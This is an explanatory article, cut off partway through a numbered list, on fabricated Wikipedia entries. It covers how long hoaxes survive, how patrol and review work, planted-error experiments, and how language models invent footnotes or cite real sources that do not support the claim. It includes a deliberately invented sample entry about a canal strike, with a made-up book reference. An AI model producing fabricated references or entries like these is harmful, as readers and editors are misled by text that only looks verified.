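# Fabricated encyclopedia entries written by AI: survival, credibility and detection

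## What is a fabricated encyclopedia entry, and who checks new ones?

A fabricated encyclopedia entry is a reference article, or a passage in one, that presents something false or unsupported as established fact. Pranksters and self-promoters have planted such entries in Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit, since its early years. Fabricated entries now also come from language models, AI systems that write text by predicting what plausibly comes next. These systems can produce a complete entry in seconds, even on a subject that does not exist.

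The short entry below is invented. There was no such strike, no such canal and no such book.

> **Wendle Lock strike**
>
> *Fact box.* Date: 3–19 March 1887. Place: Wendle Navigation, Lincolnshire. Strikers: about 140. Outcome: Sunday allowance restored.
>
> The Wendle Lock strike was a stoppage by lock-keepers on the Wendle Navigation, a canal in Lincolnshire, England. About 140 keepers left work on 3 March 1887 after the canal company withdrew their Sunday allowance. They returned on 19 March, when the company restored it.
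>
> *Sections:* Background; Course of the strike; Aftermath
>
> *See also:* Canals of the United Kingdom; Trade unions in the United Kingdom
>
> *Reference:* E. M. Harcastle, *Labour on the Inland Waterways* (1934), p. 112.

Nearly everything in the entry looks as if somebody had checked it. The tone is flat and favors neither the keepers nor the company. The dates are exact, while the number of strikers is "about 140", as a careful historian would write when the records are patchy. The fact box only repeats the text, but it looks like a second record that agrees with the first. The headings match those in entries on real strikes. Two links lead to real subjects, and the reference gives a page number in a book old enough that few readers would expect to find it online.

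"Encyclopedic form" here means the visible conventions of neutral tone, standard headings, fact boxes, internal links and footnotes. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025), a review of research on generating Wikipedia content automatically, labels the parts of a typical article, using the one on Hanger Lane tube station in London as its example. That article has a fact box with a picture, opening dates and passenger numbers, then headed sections, a reference list, a table of links to related articles, and a set of categories.

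Software could fill in this form long before language models existed. The first Wikipedia bot wrote articles from US census results, and according to Reeves and Simperl, over half of all articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions were generated automatically. But a census bot copies its population figure from a table that readers can check, while a language model can produce a figure without one.

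### Hoax articles, hoax facts and honest mistakes

Most of the older evidence on fabricated entries concerns deliberate hoaxes, and much of it comes from *Disinformation on the Web*, a 2016 study by Kumar, West and Leskovec, researchers at Stanford University and the University of Maryland. The study distinguishes hoax articles from hoax facts. A hoax article is a whole entry about a person, thing or event that does not exist, written to deceive. The study's examples include "Balboa Creole French", a language supposedly spoken on Balboa Island in California, which reportedly drew people to the island to study it.

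A hoax fact is a false statement placed in an entry about something real. In May 2005 an unregistered editor falsely wrote in a biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler that the journalist had been a suspect in the Kennedy assassinations. The claim stood for about four months. Some cases fall between a hoax fact and a hoax article. For example, a Glasgow call-centre worker wrote an entry describing himself as a highly decorated army officer. He was a real person but not an officer, and Kumar and colleagues count the entry as a hoax article.

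Language models introduce a kind of falsehood that fits neither definition, the unintended fabrication. This is false or unsupported content that a language model produces and a person publishes without meaning to deceive. It can be a whole entry or half a sentence. In the terms of *False Information on Web and Social Media*, a research survey by Kumar and Shah (2018), an unintended fabrication is misinformation, while a hoax is disinformation because its author intends to mislead. Kumar and Shah consider disinformation arguably more dangerous because its creator is malicious.

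That ranking may not hold for an encyclopedia. The reader ends up with the same false belief either way, and the honest mistake could be harder to catch. Hoaxers tend to register an account just for the hoax, which can alert patrollers, while a well-meaning editor with years of good work gives them no such warning. Some cases fall between a hoax and an honest mistake. Kumar and colleagues mention a further class of false information, which they call bullshit, where the speaker mainly wants to make a certain impression. Someone who pastes in an unread machine draft to look productive would fit this class well.

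Research has mostly counted whole hoax articles because Wikipedia keeps timestamped records of their flagging and deletion. Editors who suspect a hoax add a warning template to the article, and if they conclude that it is one, an administrator deletes the page. Kumar and colleagues could therefore collect all 21,218 articles that had gone through creation, patrol, flagging and deletion. There is no comparable record for single false sentences, because Wikipedia has no way of tagging one fact in a mostly correct article as false, and an edit that removes it looks much like any other.

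The method leaves out any hoax that nobody has flagged. It also leaves out stray unsupported sentences in entries about real subjects, such as a town or a beetle. These sentences are easy for a language model to produce and tedious for a person to find.

### How a model comes to write a footnote

Developers train a language model to continue passages of existing text. That text includes many encyclopedia articles, where a sentence containing a date and a number very often has a footnote after it. If someone asks for an entry on an 1887 canal strike, the model produces a sentence with a date and a number, then adds a footnote because one usually follows. It generates the footnote piece by piece in the same way, without consulting any book. It produces a surname that suits a British labour historian, a title with "Labour" and "Waterways" in it, a year and a page number.

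The result is sometimes still correct, because if the training text cites a famous work hundreds of times in the same words, the most likely continuation is the true reference. When the subject is obscure and there is no such repeated wording, the most likely continuation may be a blend of several real references or a plausible string that matches nothing. This produces a fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. Notabilias' *The draft with nothing behind it* (2026), a blog post from a consultancy that sells help with Wikipedia entries, lists minor public figures, startups and regional musicians as typical subjects. The model writes a tidy paragraph with a number and a date, and the footnote attached to them is "sometimes invented". Reviewers are also least likely to know enough about these subjects to notice the error.

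Many current systems search the web before they write, which removes much of this problem because the footnote then leads to a page that exists. But the search results are only more text for the model to continue from, so if the page is thin or off the subject, the next sentence may be based more on what entries of that type usually contain than on the page. A model can also write the claim first and find a source for it afterwards. Either can lead to a failed verification, where the cited source exists but does not support the claim.

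According to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup lists the entry on the beetle *Estola albosignata* as a case where an AI-written passage cited real German and French publications that were off topic. The French one was about a different organism. A quick search may be enough to expose a made-up book, but to find the fault in the beetle entry, somebody had to read the German and French papers.

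Expert reviewers also miss fabricated references. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and the computer-security conference USENIX Security contained at least two references that an AI model had probably invented. This suggests that people seldom look up a correctly formatted reference, though the estimate doesn't cover Wikipedia.

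Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that newer models invent less, though he still called the problem "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). This was his opinion, and he gave no error rate.

### The life of a new article

Since January 2006, only logged-in users have been able to create articles on English Wikipedia, so every new article, including a hoax, has an account behind it. In November 2007, Wikipedia introduced patrol, in which experienced volunteers check each new article. Patrollers work from a list of new articles, try to judge whether each one is truthful, and either mark it as legitimate or flag it with a template.

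Any editor can also flag an article later, using one template for blatant hoaxes and another for less obvious ones. Editors then discuss the article and either delete it or remove the template, although an administrator can delete a blatant hoax on sight. Kumar and colleagues found that, of the flagged articles that end in deletion, 88% were gone within a day of being flagged and 99% within a month.

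They define survival time as the time from an article's patrol until an editor flags it as a hoax. Measuring from patrol made sense in their data because volunteers had patrolled 80% of new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. Of the hoaxes that editors eventually caught, most were caught during patrol, but about one in a hundred lasted more than a year.

Those speeds belong to the Wikipedia of a decade ago. The system now has two entrances, and a queue at each.

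Since 2018, newer editors have not been able to publish an article directly. They submit a draft to Articles for Creation, where an experienced editor approves it, declines it with a reason so that the author can try again, or rejects it for good. Reviewers can also have a draft deleted. Samwalton9-WMF (2025), in *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process*, counted 12,209 drafts approved in 2024 and 104,986 deleted. Wikipedia deletes any draft that nobody has edited for six months, so an unknown share of the deleted drafts were abandoned rather than deleted at a reviewer's request.

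Submissions rose by about 23% in 2025, partly because people resubmitted the same drafts. The number of distinct drafts grew by only about 13%. Machine-written text is an obvious possible cause, and concern about it prompted the count, but the figures don't establish that it caused the rise. Approvals rose about as fast as refusals, and many poor machine-written drafts ought to have made refusals rise faster.

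More established editors publish directly, and their articles go to New Pages Patrol, the current version of the patrol that the 2016 study measured. Its reviewers should have been registered for at least 90 days and have made at least 500 edits to articles, according to Wikipedia's *New pages patrol/Reviewers/Guidelines for granting*. They look for hoaxes, test edits, duplicates, attacks on living people and advertising. Since March 2026 they have also had to apply a guideline restricting text written by language models. Reviewers can mark an article as reviewed, tag its faults or nominate it for deletion. They can also move it back to draft, according to Wikipedia's new pages patrol page. Articles by editors with the "autopatrolled" right skip this check because they are automatically marked as reviewed.

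While an article waits for review, it carries a request, in an invisible tag, that outside search engines not list it, but anyone with the address can read it. The tag comes off when a reviewer approves the article or when the article is 90 days old, whichever comes first, as developers explain in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reviewed new articles not indexed on Google*, a 2026 thread in the task tracker for Wikipedia's software. After 90 days, the article becomes searchable even if no reviewer has opened it, and Notabilias' *New page patrol* (2026) reports that many articles become searchable this way without review every month.

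How long the typical wait is now, nobody in that developers' thread could say. In April 2026 they were still sketching a table that would record each article's creation and review dates. What exists is scattered evidence of long waits:

- One article that the thread discusses, on the Nova Scotia Guard, appeared on 1 July 2025 and got its review on 6 September.
- A bot's list of science and technology articles, Wikipedia's *NPP sorting/STEM* (2026), had 603 unreviewed entries on 25 March 2026, a few of them dating from the previous July. Such a list shows only the pages still waiting, so it over-represents the slow cases.
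- Reviewers had asked in 2022 for the 90-day limit to go, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Extend PageTriageMaxAge (noindex) for unpatrolled articles at enwiki*. They cited a backlog of 14,000 articles, and one volunteer estimated that of some 750 authorised reviewers only about 100 did any significant amount of patrolling. The developers' tracker lists the request as declined.

These delays make the old definition of survival time misleading. If a hoax waited 67 days for review, as the Nova Scotia Guard article did, and the reviewer flagged it at once, the 2016 method would give it a survival time of roughly zero days, even though it had been in public view for all 67.

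### Three numbers for judging a test

Patrollers, detection software and ordinary readers can all be treated as tests that sort articles into suspect and fine. Three measures are often used to judge these tests.

The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that a test wrongly flags. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) ran AI-text detectors on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. These detectors estimate whether a model wrote a passage, not whether the passage is true. The paper treated articles from before March 2022 as human-written and set each detector to flag no more than 1% of them. One detector, GPTZero, flagged 156 of the new articles. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would have flagged about 29 even if people had written them all.

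The base rate is the share of all checked items that are fabricated, and it affects how likely a flag is to be right. If 100 of 10,000 new articles are hoaxes, a base rate of 1%, a test that catches 90% of hoaxes and has a false-positive rate of 5% will flag 90 hoaxes and 495 genuine articles, so only about 15% of its flags will be right. If 1,000 of the articles were hoaxes, the same test would flag 900 hoaxes and 450 genuine articles, and about 67% of its flags would be right. These figures are invented, but the effect is general. It matters because researchers often test classifiers on sets that are half hoaxes, a proportion patrollers never encounter.

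AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a classifier ranks a random hoax above a random genuine article. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Suppose a classifier gives two hoaxes suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine articles scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hoax scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one hoax and one genuine article (the exception is 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUC is five sixths, or about 83%. Adding more genuine articles with the same spread of scores would leave the AUC unchanged but increase the number of false alarms, so a classifier with an excellent AUC can still flag mostly genuine articles for patrollers to check.

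## How long do fabricated entries survive before anyone notices?

Before language models, editors of English Wikipedia caught most hoax articles almost at once and overlooked a few for years. Kumar and colleagues measured how long all 21,218 hoaxes in their study survived between being patrolled and being flagged. The percentages in this table are theirs, and the last column applies them to the total.

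| Time since patrol | Flagged by then | Not yet flagged | Hoaxes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | about 2,120 |
| 1 day | 92% | 8% | about 1,700 |
| 1 week | 94% | 6% | about 1,270 |
| 1 month | 96% | 4% | about 850 |
| 1 year | about 99% | about 1% | about 210 |

Editors caught 90% of hoaxes within an hour of patrol, which in effect means the patrol itself caught them. Detection then slowed sharply, reaching 92% after a day, 94% after a week and 96% after about four weeks.

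Individual patrollers missed more hoaxes than the table suggests. In another part of the study, Kumar and colleagues found that patrollers had flagged 12,901 hoaxes and let through 2,692, about one in six of the total. Since only around 2,120 hoaxes lasted an hour, other editors must have caught several hundred of the missed ones within an hour.

### Why a hoax looks safer the longer it lasts

Only 8% of hoaxes survived more than a day. Kumar and colleagues put the chance of those hoaxes lasting at least one more day at 90%, one more month at 50% and one more year at 18%. These chances kept rising as the hoaxes got older.

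If 8% of hoaxes lasted a day and 4% lasted a month, half of those that lasted a day also lasted a month (4 ÷ 8 = 50%). If 1% lasted a year, the same calculation gives 12.5% (1 ÷ 8), well short of 18%.

Rounding can explain the difference. If the 18% is right, about 1.4% of all hoaxes lasted the extra year (18% of 8%), which "one in a hundred" rounds loosely. So the number that lasted over a year was probably nearer 300 than the 210 in the table. The table's figure for a week is also slightly off, as the study's exact count of hoaxes that lasted at least seven days is 1,175.

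The share of remaining hoaxes that editors catch each day can fall over time even if no individual hoax gets harder to catch, because editors remove the easy ones first. In a hypothetical example, pranksters plant 1,000 hoaxes on the same day. Of these, 900 are crude, and editors catch 90% of the remaining crude ones each day. The other 100 are careful, and editors catch only 1% of the remaining careful ones each day.

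| Day | Crude hoaxes at start | Careful hoaxes at start | Share of all hoaxes caught that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 81% |
| 2 | 90 | 99 | 43% |
| 3 | 9 | 98 | 8% |
| 4 | 1 | 97 | 2% |
| 5 | 0 | 96 | 1% |

A careful hoax is as hard to catch on day 5 as on day 1. The share of hoaxes caught each day falls from 81% to 1% only because the crude ones have already been caught.

Of the hoaxes that outlived their first day, 18% lasted another year. If they had all faced the same steady risk, with half of them disappearing each month, only about one in 4,000 would have lasted that long. Either some were far harder to catch than others, or the risk to each one fell with time.

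Both probably happened. After patrol, a hoax no longer faces its most suspicious readers. Kumar and colleagues also warn against treating long survival as proof of skill. A hoax may last because its author disguised it well, or because one patroller was careless and hardly anyone opened the page afterwards.

### How many people read them

Most hoaxes that lasted had few readers. Kumar and colleagues counted daily views of the 1,175 hoaxes that survived at least a week, leaving out the days around patrol and flagging, when many visitors would have been editors. The median hoax got 3 views a day, and 86% got fewer than 10. About 1%, roughly a dozen articles, got 100 or more.

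Genuine articles created on the same days got only slightly more views, with a median of 3.5. The hoaxes were therefore obscure mostly because new Wikipedia articles generally get few views.

The study also found that the longer a hoax lasted, the more views it collected. This contradicts a hypothesis the study tested, that each hoax survives until a certain number of people have seen it because a fixed share of visitors will recognise it as false and report it. If that were true, short-lived and long-lived hoaxes would have collected about the same number of views in total.

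Hoaxes with more daily traffic tended to survive for less time, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.23, where −1 would mean that more traffic always went with a shorter life). 375 hoaxes had more than 1,000 views, and 24 had more than 10,000. Some of those views came from bots, but the pattern held when the researchers subtracted a constant amount of bot traffic. Ordinary readers evidently rarely notice a well-made hoax, or rarely tell anyone when they do.

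Links from elsewhere were also rare. Kumar and colleagues had five months of Wikipedia's server logs, which record the page each visitor came from. Of 862 hoaxes that could have had visitors in that time, only 213 had any after the researchers excluded visits close to an article's creation, patrol, flagging or deletion. Those 213 had 23,353 views in total.

The average hoax had 1.1 incoming links that somebody followed. The median hoax had none, and 7% had five or more. For hoaxes with at least one such link, an average of 35% of the links came from search engines, 29% from other Wikipedia articles, and nearly all the rest from elsewhere on the web. The method counts all search-engine visits to an article as a single link. It also misses links that nobody clicked during those five months and all mentions in print, so it probably understates how widely other writers relied on the hoaxes.

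### Planting errors on purpose

Since Wikipedia keeps no record of single false sentences, the people who wanted to time their removal planted some themselves.

In 2004 Alexander Halavais, a communications scholar, made 13 false changes to 13 Wikipedia articles. He planned to correct them after two weeks and expected most to last that long. Editors undid all 13 within hours, according to a CommerceNet post that quotes his announcement.

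The test was too easy to support admirers' conclusion that Wikipedia is self-correcting. Halavais made all the changes from one account, and Wikipedia lists every edit an account makes, so an editor who spotted one error could quickly find the other twelve. Halavais had also announced the experiment online while the errors were still in place, which may have prompted people to look for them.

For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher P. D. Magnus inserted what he called fibs into articles on philosophers in late 2007 and tried to make the edits harder to trace. His raw data, *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, list 36 fibs. Within 48 hours, editors removed 15 of them (42%), put a warning on 3 more and left the other 18 untouched.

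Editors did not always remove absurd claims quickly. The claim that Hegel, while drunk, ran naked through the foyer of his house chanting the Lord's Prayer lasted almost eight hours. Nobody removed the claim that J. M. E. McTaggart owned the sword that cut off the astronomer Tycho Brahe's nose. A false claim about David Hume's wrestling was still there after 48 hours, and an editor flagged it only after coming to the page to remove a vandal's obscenities.

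*48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) gives a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes, but this covers only the fibs that got a response. Half of the 36 fibs got none in two days, so the median for all of them was at least about two days. Magnus could not completely hide his trail of edits. According to Anderson, editors on "vandal patrol", who can check what else a suspicious user has changed, caught 20–25% of the fibs.

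Magnus repeated the experiment for *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and found "surprisingly similar results". Between the two experiments, Wikipedia had started using ClueBot NG, a program that automatically reverts vandalism. Such tools apparently did little against subtle, plausible falsehoods, although an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest improvement.

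Gregory Kohs, a critic of Wikipedia, ran a longer test and published the results himself in 2015. He put false claims into 30 articles, and in about 19 of them (63%) the claims lasted for weeks or months, according to an account quoted in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015). Three of the claims alone had over 125,000 views between them. One was that inflammation hurts because the body releases rhyolite, a volcanic rock.

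Halavais's 13 errors were all removed within hours, half of Magnus's 36 were removed or flagged within two days, and most of Kohs's 30 were still there after weeks. Differences in method could explain much of this apparent contradiction. Halavais's errors were easy to trace from one to the next, while most of Magnus's were not, and Kohs waited far longer than either. All three samples are too small to give a reliable rate for Wikipedia as a whole.

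Many people also think nobody should run such experiments, since readers haven't agreed to be misled and volunteers spend their time removing the errors. The CommerceNet post expresses amazement at how quickly editors repaired Halavais's changes but still calls it "a terrible idea to vandalize Wikipedia like this". Halavais later became a vice president of the Association of Internet Researchers, which publishes guidance on research ethics. Silicon Valley Watcher's *A reader writes internet research ethics org appoints a wikipedia vandal* includes an angry letter objecting to the appointment.

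Promises to correct the falsehoods afterwards can fail too. Kohs had repaired eight of his 30 articles when an administrator blocked his account. Another editor then began restoring the falsehoods, reasoning that editors must undo whatever a blocked user has done.

These objections limit what experiments can measure, because a researcher who stops after two days to limit harm cannot learn whether an entry would have survived for six months. Even a false entry that lasts about a day can cause harm. In 2009 Shane Fitzgerald, a student in Dublin, added an invented quotation to the article on the composer Maurice Jarre. Editors removed it twice on the same day, once after six minutes, but his third attempt lasted about 25 hours, and news media picked up the quotation. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The wikiback effect*, the readers' editor of the *Guardian* noted that Wikipedia's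 editors had been more sceptical of it than professional journalists were.

All of these falsehoods arrived as new edits, which appear on lists that volunteers watch. Correction is much slower when a claim becomes unreliable without an edit to the article, as when a journal retracts a paper that Wikipedia already cites. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) describes a study of 1,181 citations to retracted papers. Editors had added just over half of them before the retraction, and the median time to correction for that group was 3.68 years.

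Wikipedia citations to retracted papers are a useful guide to what happens after the first inspection. The sentence reads well and the footnote leads to a real paper, so the only way to find the problem is to check the source again. The comparison is limited, because a retracted paper is not a fabrication by a Wikipedia editor, and many such papers may support only a minor point.

### Hoaxes that nobody found

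The 2016 data include only hoaxes that editors eventually caught, so the one in a hundred that lasted over a year is a share of caught hoaxes, not of all hoaxes.

How much this matters depends on how many hoaxes went undetected. Suppose another 1,000 had been on Wikipedia for over a year without anyone noticing. The share flagged within an hour would fall only from 90% to about 86%, but the share lasting more than a year would rise from 1% to about 5.5%. The study therefore gives a fairly reliable estimate of how quickly patrollers flag hoaxes, but a weak one of how many last.

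The study also missed recent hoaxes that editors were slow to catch. A hoax created six months before the researchers collected their data could be included only if an editor caught it within those six months. The slower cases were still on Wikipedia, looking like ordinary articles.

Some previously undiscovered hoaxes have since come to light. The classifier that Kumar and colleagues built found one after 6 years and 11 months. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported two, discovered in the same month, that had each lasted more than 14 years. The blog post *seventeen year wikipedia hoax* (2026) describes a fictional composer's biography that lasted from June 2008 until February 2026. That hoax was live throughout the 2016 study, which had no way to count it. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that Wikipedia's own list of hoaxes included the warning that "many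 hoaxes remain undiscovered".

The editor who exposed the composer article thinks a similar one would not survive an hour today. That may be right for a biography with no reliable sources, but a language model will supply sources, and a reviewer then has to check whether they exist.

*The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Elebiary and Ciampaglia, 2023) examines 190 entries from Wikipedia's public list of hoaxes, which accepts those that went unnoticed for over a month or that reliable media discussed. Most of the 190 dated from 2005 to 2007, and the numbers declined from 2008. Elebiary and Ciampaglia connect the decline with the start of patrol in November 2007 and the peak of activity on English Wikipedia around that time. The real decline may be smaller than it looks, because later hoaxes have had less time to be discovered.

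Outsiders can hardly recheck the original survival curve, because Wikipedia had deleted most of the hoaxes and the researchers saw them under a non-disclosure agreement. Stanford's network-analysis project, SNAP, offers only 64 of them on its *Wikipedia hoaxes* data page, each with a genuine article for comparison, and that is too few to rebuild the curve. The page also describes all 64 as having at least 100 views a day, whereas the paper reports only about a dozen hoaxes at that level. The page's description is probably a mistake.

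### What is known about machine-written text

As of December 2026, nobody has published an equivalent survival curve for model-written entries. The closest measurement comes from Korean Wikipedia, where a volunteer built WikiVault, an editing tool that uses a language model mainly to translate articles from English. The tool visibly tags every edit, so researchers can follow its articles from the first day.

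*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compared new WikiVault articles with similar articles from the same period. In the week they were created, the WikiVault articles were 13.6 percentage points more likely to lose some of their text. The difference shrank to 2 points the following week and stayed below 1 point after that.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern for hoaxes, which got early attention and then very little. The resemblance may not mean much, because experienced editors made most of these articles, the community had approved the tool, and deleting a clumsy phrase counts the same as deleting a falsehood. Some of the early deletions may have come from the articles' own authors, since one told the researchers that they usually published the machine's translation straight away and planned to review it later. Another editor mentioned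 3,366 translations still waiting for review.

Low removal rates are not conclusive either. *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (2026) reports a trial in which 256 editors published 2,125 machine-written short descriptions of articles. Other users reverted only 20, too few for the researchers to draw conclusions. The descriptions may have been good, since an editor had approved each one, or hardly anyone may have looked at them again. The researchers asked human graders to judge the descriptions instead.

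General figures suggest that Wikipedia still quickly reverts the bad edits it catches. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) examined newcomers' first 14 days and found 16,381 article edits tagged as reverted. About three quarters of the reversals (12,666) came within 48 hours, although newcomers made 1,375 of those themselves, mostly to undo small corrections or test edits. Like the median in Magnus's experiment, the three-quarters figure leaves out bad edits that nobody reverted.

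Direct evidence also shows that machine-written errors can stand until somebody looks for them. In 2025, Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university students write Wikipedia articles as coursework, reviewed its participants' work and found faulty articles that ordinary patrol had not removed. Its staff write in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that the program had "unknowingly contributed to misinformation on Wikipedia".

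The data for a proper survival curve may now exist. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 11,882 tags that editors placed on English Wikipedia pages between October 2024 and September 2026 to mark suspected AI-generated text. They studied the evidence editors cite rather than how long tagging took, but someone could measure the delay by tracing each tagged passage back to the edit that introduced it.

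Such a curve would still leave out text that nobody had tagged. Three editors placed 70% of the tags, so a change in their habits could look like a change in how long machine-written text survives. The tags also mark text that editors suspect a machine wrote, and that text may be entirely accurate.

Until somebody does this work, the two-group example gives some idea of what could change. Crude hoaxes are easy to catch partly because they don't look like encyclopedia articles, and any prankster can use a language model to fix that. Suppose pranksters turned 400 of the 900 crude hoaxes into careful ones this way, leaving 500 in each group. Editors would catch about 46% of all the hoaxes on the first day, down from 81%. After four days about 480 would remain, compared with 96 before, even though editors were as good at catching each kind as before.

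## Why did the longest-lived hoaxes last?

People usually look to famous cases to explain why a few hoaxes lasted so long, because survival figures don't show what those hoaxes had in common. One common explanation is that they were polished, so readers and reviewers assumed somebody had checked them. The other is that they were obscure and hardly anyone opened the page.

| Hoax | Time on Wikipedia | Length and sourcing | How it came to light | Where it had spread |
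|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar'Edo Wens, an Aboriginal god | May 2005 to March 2015 | Two sentences, no sources | A hoax warning, five years after a warning about missing sources | Four other language editions, a book on atheism, a novel |
| Bicholim conflict, a war in India | July 2007 to December 2012 | 4,500 words, invented books | An editor working on faulty book numbers | Dozens of websites, books compiled from Wikipedia |
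| Alan MacMasters, inventor of the toaster | February 2012 to mid-2022 | One false claim, later a biography with many references | A schoolboy's doubts about the photograph | Newspapers, over a dozen books, official websites |
| Zhemao's medieval Russia | 2012 to June 2022 | Over 200 linked articles, with a mix of real and fake sources | A novelist's comparison with Russian Wikipedia | English, Arabic and Russian editions |
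| Amberlihisar, an Ottoman fortress | January to December 2023 | Over 2,000 words, 22 references | No published explanation | No known spread |

People wrote the first four. The fortress article came from a language model.

### Two sentences that nobody questioned

The Jar'Edo Wens hoax was unpolished. In May 2005, someone at an Australian internet address created a two-sentence article about an Aboriginal god of knowledge and strength named Jar'Edo Wens, probably "Jared Owens" with the spacing and punctuation changed. The same person added a god called "Yohrmum" to a list of Australian deities and stopped editing after eleven minutes.

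Editors removed Yohrmum from the list fairly quickly, while Jar'Edo Wens lasted nearly ten years on its own page. The same author added both jokes within a few minutes, so the difference may be due to how many people looked at each page. "Yohrmum" may also be a more obvious joke.

An editor tagged the article in August 2009 for several faults, including its lack of sources, but nobody flagged it as a possible hoax until November 2014. Its author had also avoided the main check on new articles. In May 2005 unregistered users could still create articles, and patrol did not begin until more than two years later.

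Versions of the article appeared in the French, Polish, Russian and Turkish Wikipedias. A 2012 book on atheism included Jar'Edo Wens in a list of 500 gods that people no longer worship, and Kumar and colleagues mention a science fiction book with a character named after him.

Another unimportant page was the article on Kalloor, supposedly a place in Tamil Nadu, India, connected to the death of Thomas the Apostle. An editor nominated it for deletion in May 2024 as a possible hoax without verifiable sources. In *The lore of Kalloor*, Svampesky (2024) calls the article "insignificant", which made it a safe example for discussing the effects of original information on Wikipedia.

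*Hoaxes draw media attention; Sue Gardner's op-ed; Women of Wikipedia* (Kolbe, 2013) quotes a *Telegraph* writer's estimate that nobody was watching "tens or even hundreds of thousands of articles" on Wikipedia.

### A war with a quality badge

The Bicholim conflict was supposedly a war between Portugal and India's Maratha Empire in 1640–41. The Wikipedia article on it ran to 4,500 words, according to UPI (2013). In October 2007, three months after the article was created, a reviewer approved it as a "good article", Wikipedia's grade for entries that meet a set of quality standards. It kept the grade for five years.

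Historians usually date the Maratha Empire from 1674, more than thirty years after the supposed war, so a reader who knew the period had good reason to be suspicious. But "good article" reviewers often don't know the subject. Resident Mario (2013) explains in *An article is a construct* that most are veterans of the review process or experienced editors helping with a backlog, and that they rarely check the sources.

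The author also nominated the article for "featured" status, the highest grade. Reviewers refused because it relied too heavily on "a few weak sources", according to HuffPost's *Wikipedia Hoax 'Bicholim Conflict' Deleted From Site*. They were right to question the quality of the sources, but they did not discover that the cited books did not exist.

Resident Mario sorts false content into three kinds by how likely it is to fool an editor. Editors often remove or tag a statement with no reference. They seldom check whether a real source supports a statement, and are even less likely to look up an invented source, especially one that is supposedly offline. Jar'Edo Wens is an exception, since it had no references and outlasted Bicholim by more than four years.

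Even a suspicious editor can fail to check a source, as a comment under Resident Mario's article shows. In 2008, Minh Nguyễn nominated an article on Chen Fang, supposedly a mayor, for deletion because news reports named someone else as mayor. The hoaxer removed the deletion notice and cited a source behind a paywall. Nguyễn promised to look it up when he returned to campus from an internship, but never did.

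An editor called ShelfSkewed finally uncovered the Bicholim hoax while working through a list of articles with invalid ISBNs, the numbers that identify published books. The last digit of an ISBN is calculated from the others, so software can detect an invalid number without any information about the book. ShelfSkewed then searched for one of the article's main sources, *Mistrust between States*, supposedly published by Oxford University Press in 1996. According to the deletion request, quoted in Khabar's *DON’T RE-LIE ON WIKIPEDIA*, the book did not appear in the library catalogue WorldCat, on the publisher's site or at two used-book sellers. An administrator deleted the article the same day.

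Another editor said the hoax had been easy to detect, and advised suspicion of any article whose subject and main references cannot be confirmed online. Following that advice would have exposed Bicholim, but it would also cast doubt on honest articles about little-known history that rely on old printed books.

### Two hundred articles that supported each other

On Chinese Wikipedia, an editor known as Zhemao relied on the scale of her hoax and her reputation as well as polished writing. Between 2012 and 2022 she wrote over 200 linked articles about medieval Russia, full of invented detail, the longest of them nearly the length of a novel. One article described the soil, refining methods and social history of a silver mine at Kashin, a real town that had no such mine.

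Zhemao could not read Russian, so she machine-translated Russian sources and made up details to fill the gaps. She then wrote more articles to support what she had invented. A reader who doubted one article could follow its links and find others consistent with it.

She cited a nonexistent Chinese translation of Sergey Solovyov's real 29-volume history of Russia. A citation on medieval mining led to an article about modern automated mining. Chinese Wikipedia's editors usually checked that an article had sources and was not plagiarised, but not whether obscure foreign sources supported the text.

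She also gave them reasons to trust her. She claimed a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to make it look as if others supported her. In early 2022 a veteran editor gave her an award for her work.

A few months later, the novelist Yifan came across the Kashin mine while researching a book. Yifan noticed that the matching Russian Wikipedia articles were much shorter or missing, which was odd for events in Russian history. Russian speakers then helped check the references and found that some of the cited pages and editions did not exist. Yifan published the findings in June 2022, and editors deleted most of the articles that month.

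Zhemao's method closely resembles what a language model does when a search returns little information, but she took ten years to write a few hundred articles.

Invented entries are older than Wikipedia. *Appletons' Cyclopædia of American Biography*, a printed reference work from the 1880s, included many biographies of people who never existed. An editor mentions them in a comment under Kolbe's article, and the online library Wikisource has a list. In a printed work, an invented biography has the same typeface and binding as the genuine ones, so its author doesn't have to make it look professional. A reader who finds the error also can't remove it from the copies already in libraries.

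### How a false claim acquires real sources

Alan MacMasters was a real student, but he did not invent the toaster. His case is a good example of circular citation, in which a false claim passes from an encyclopedia into another publication, which an editor then cites to support it. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, an investigation from November 2022, makes it possible to follow the steps:

1. On 6 February 2012 a lecturer warned a class against relying on Wikipedia and mentioned that a friend had named himself there as the toaster's inventor. A student called Alex replaced that name with the name of the friend in the next seat, Alan MacMasters, and added that he had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893.
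2. The *Daily Mirror* repeated the claim in a list of British inventions. Other publications did the same.
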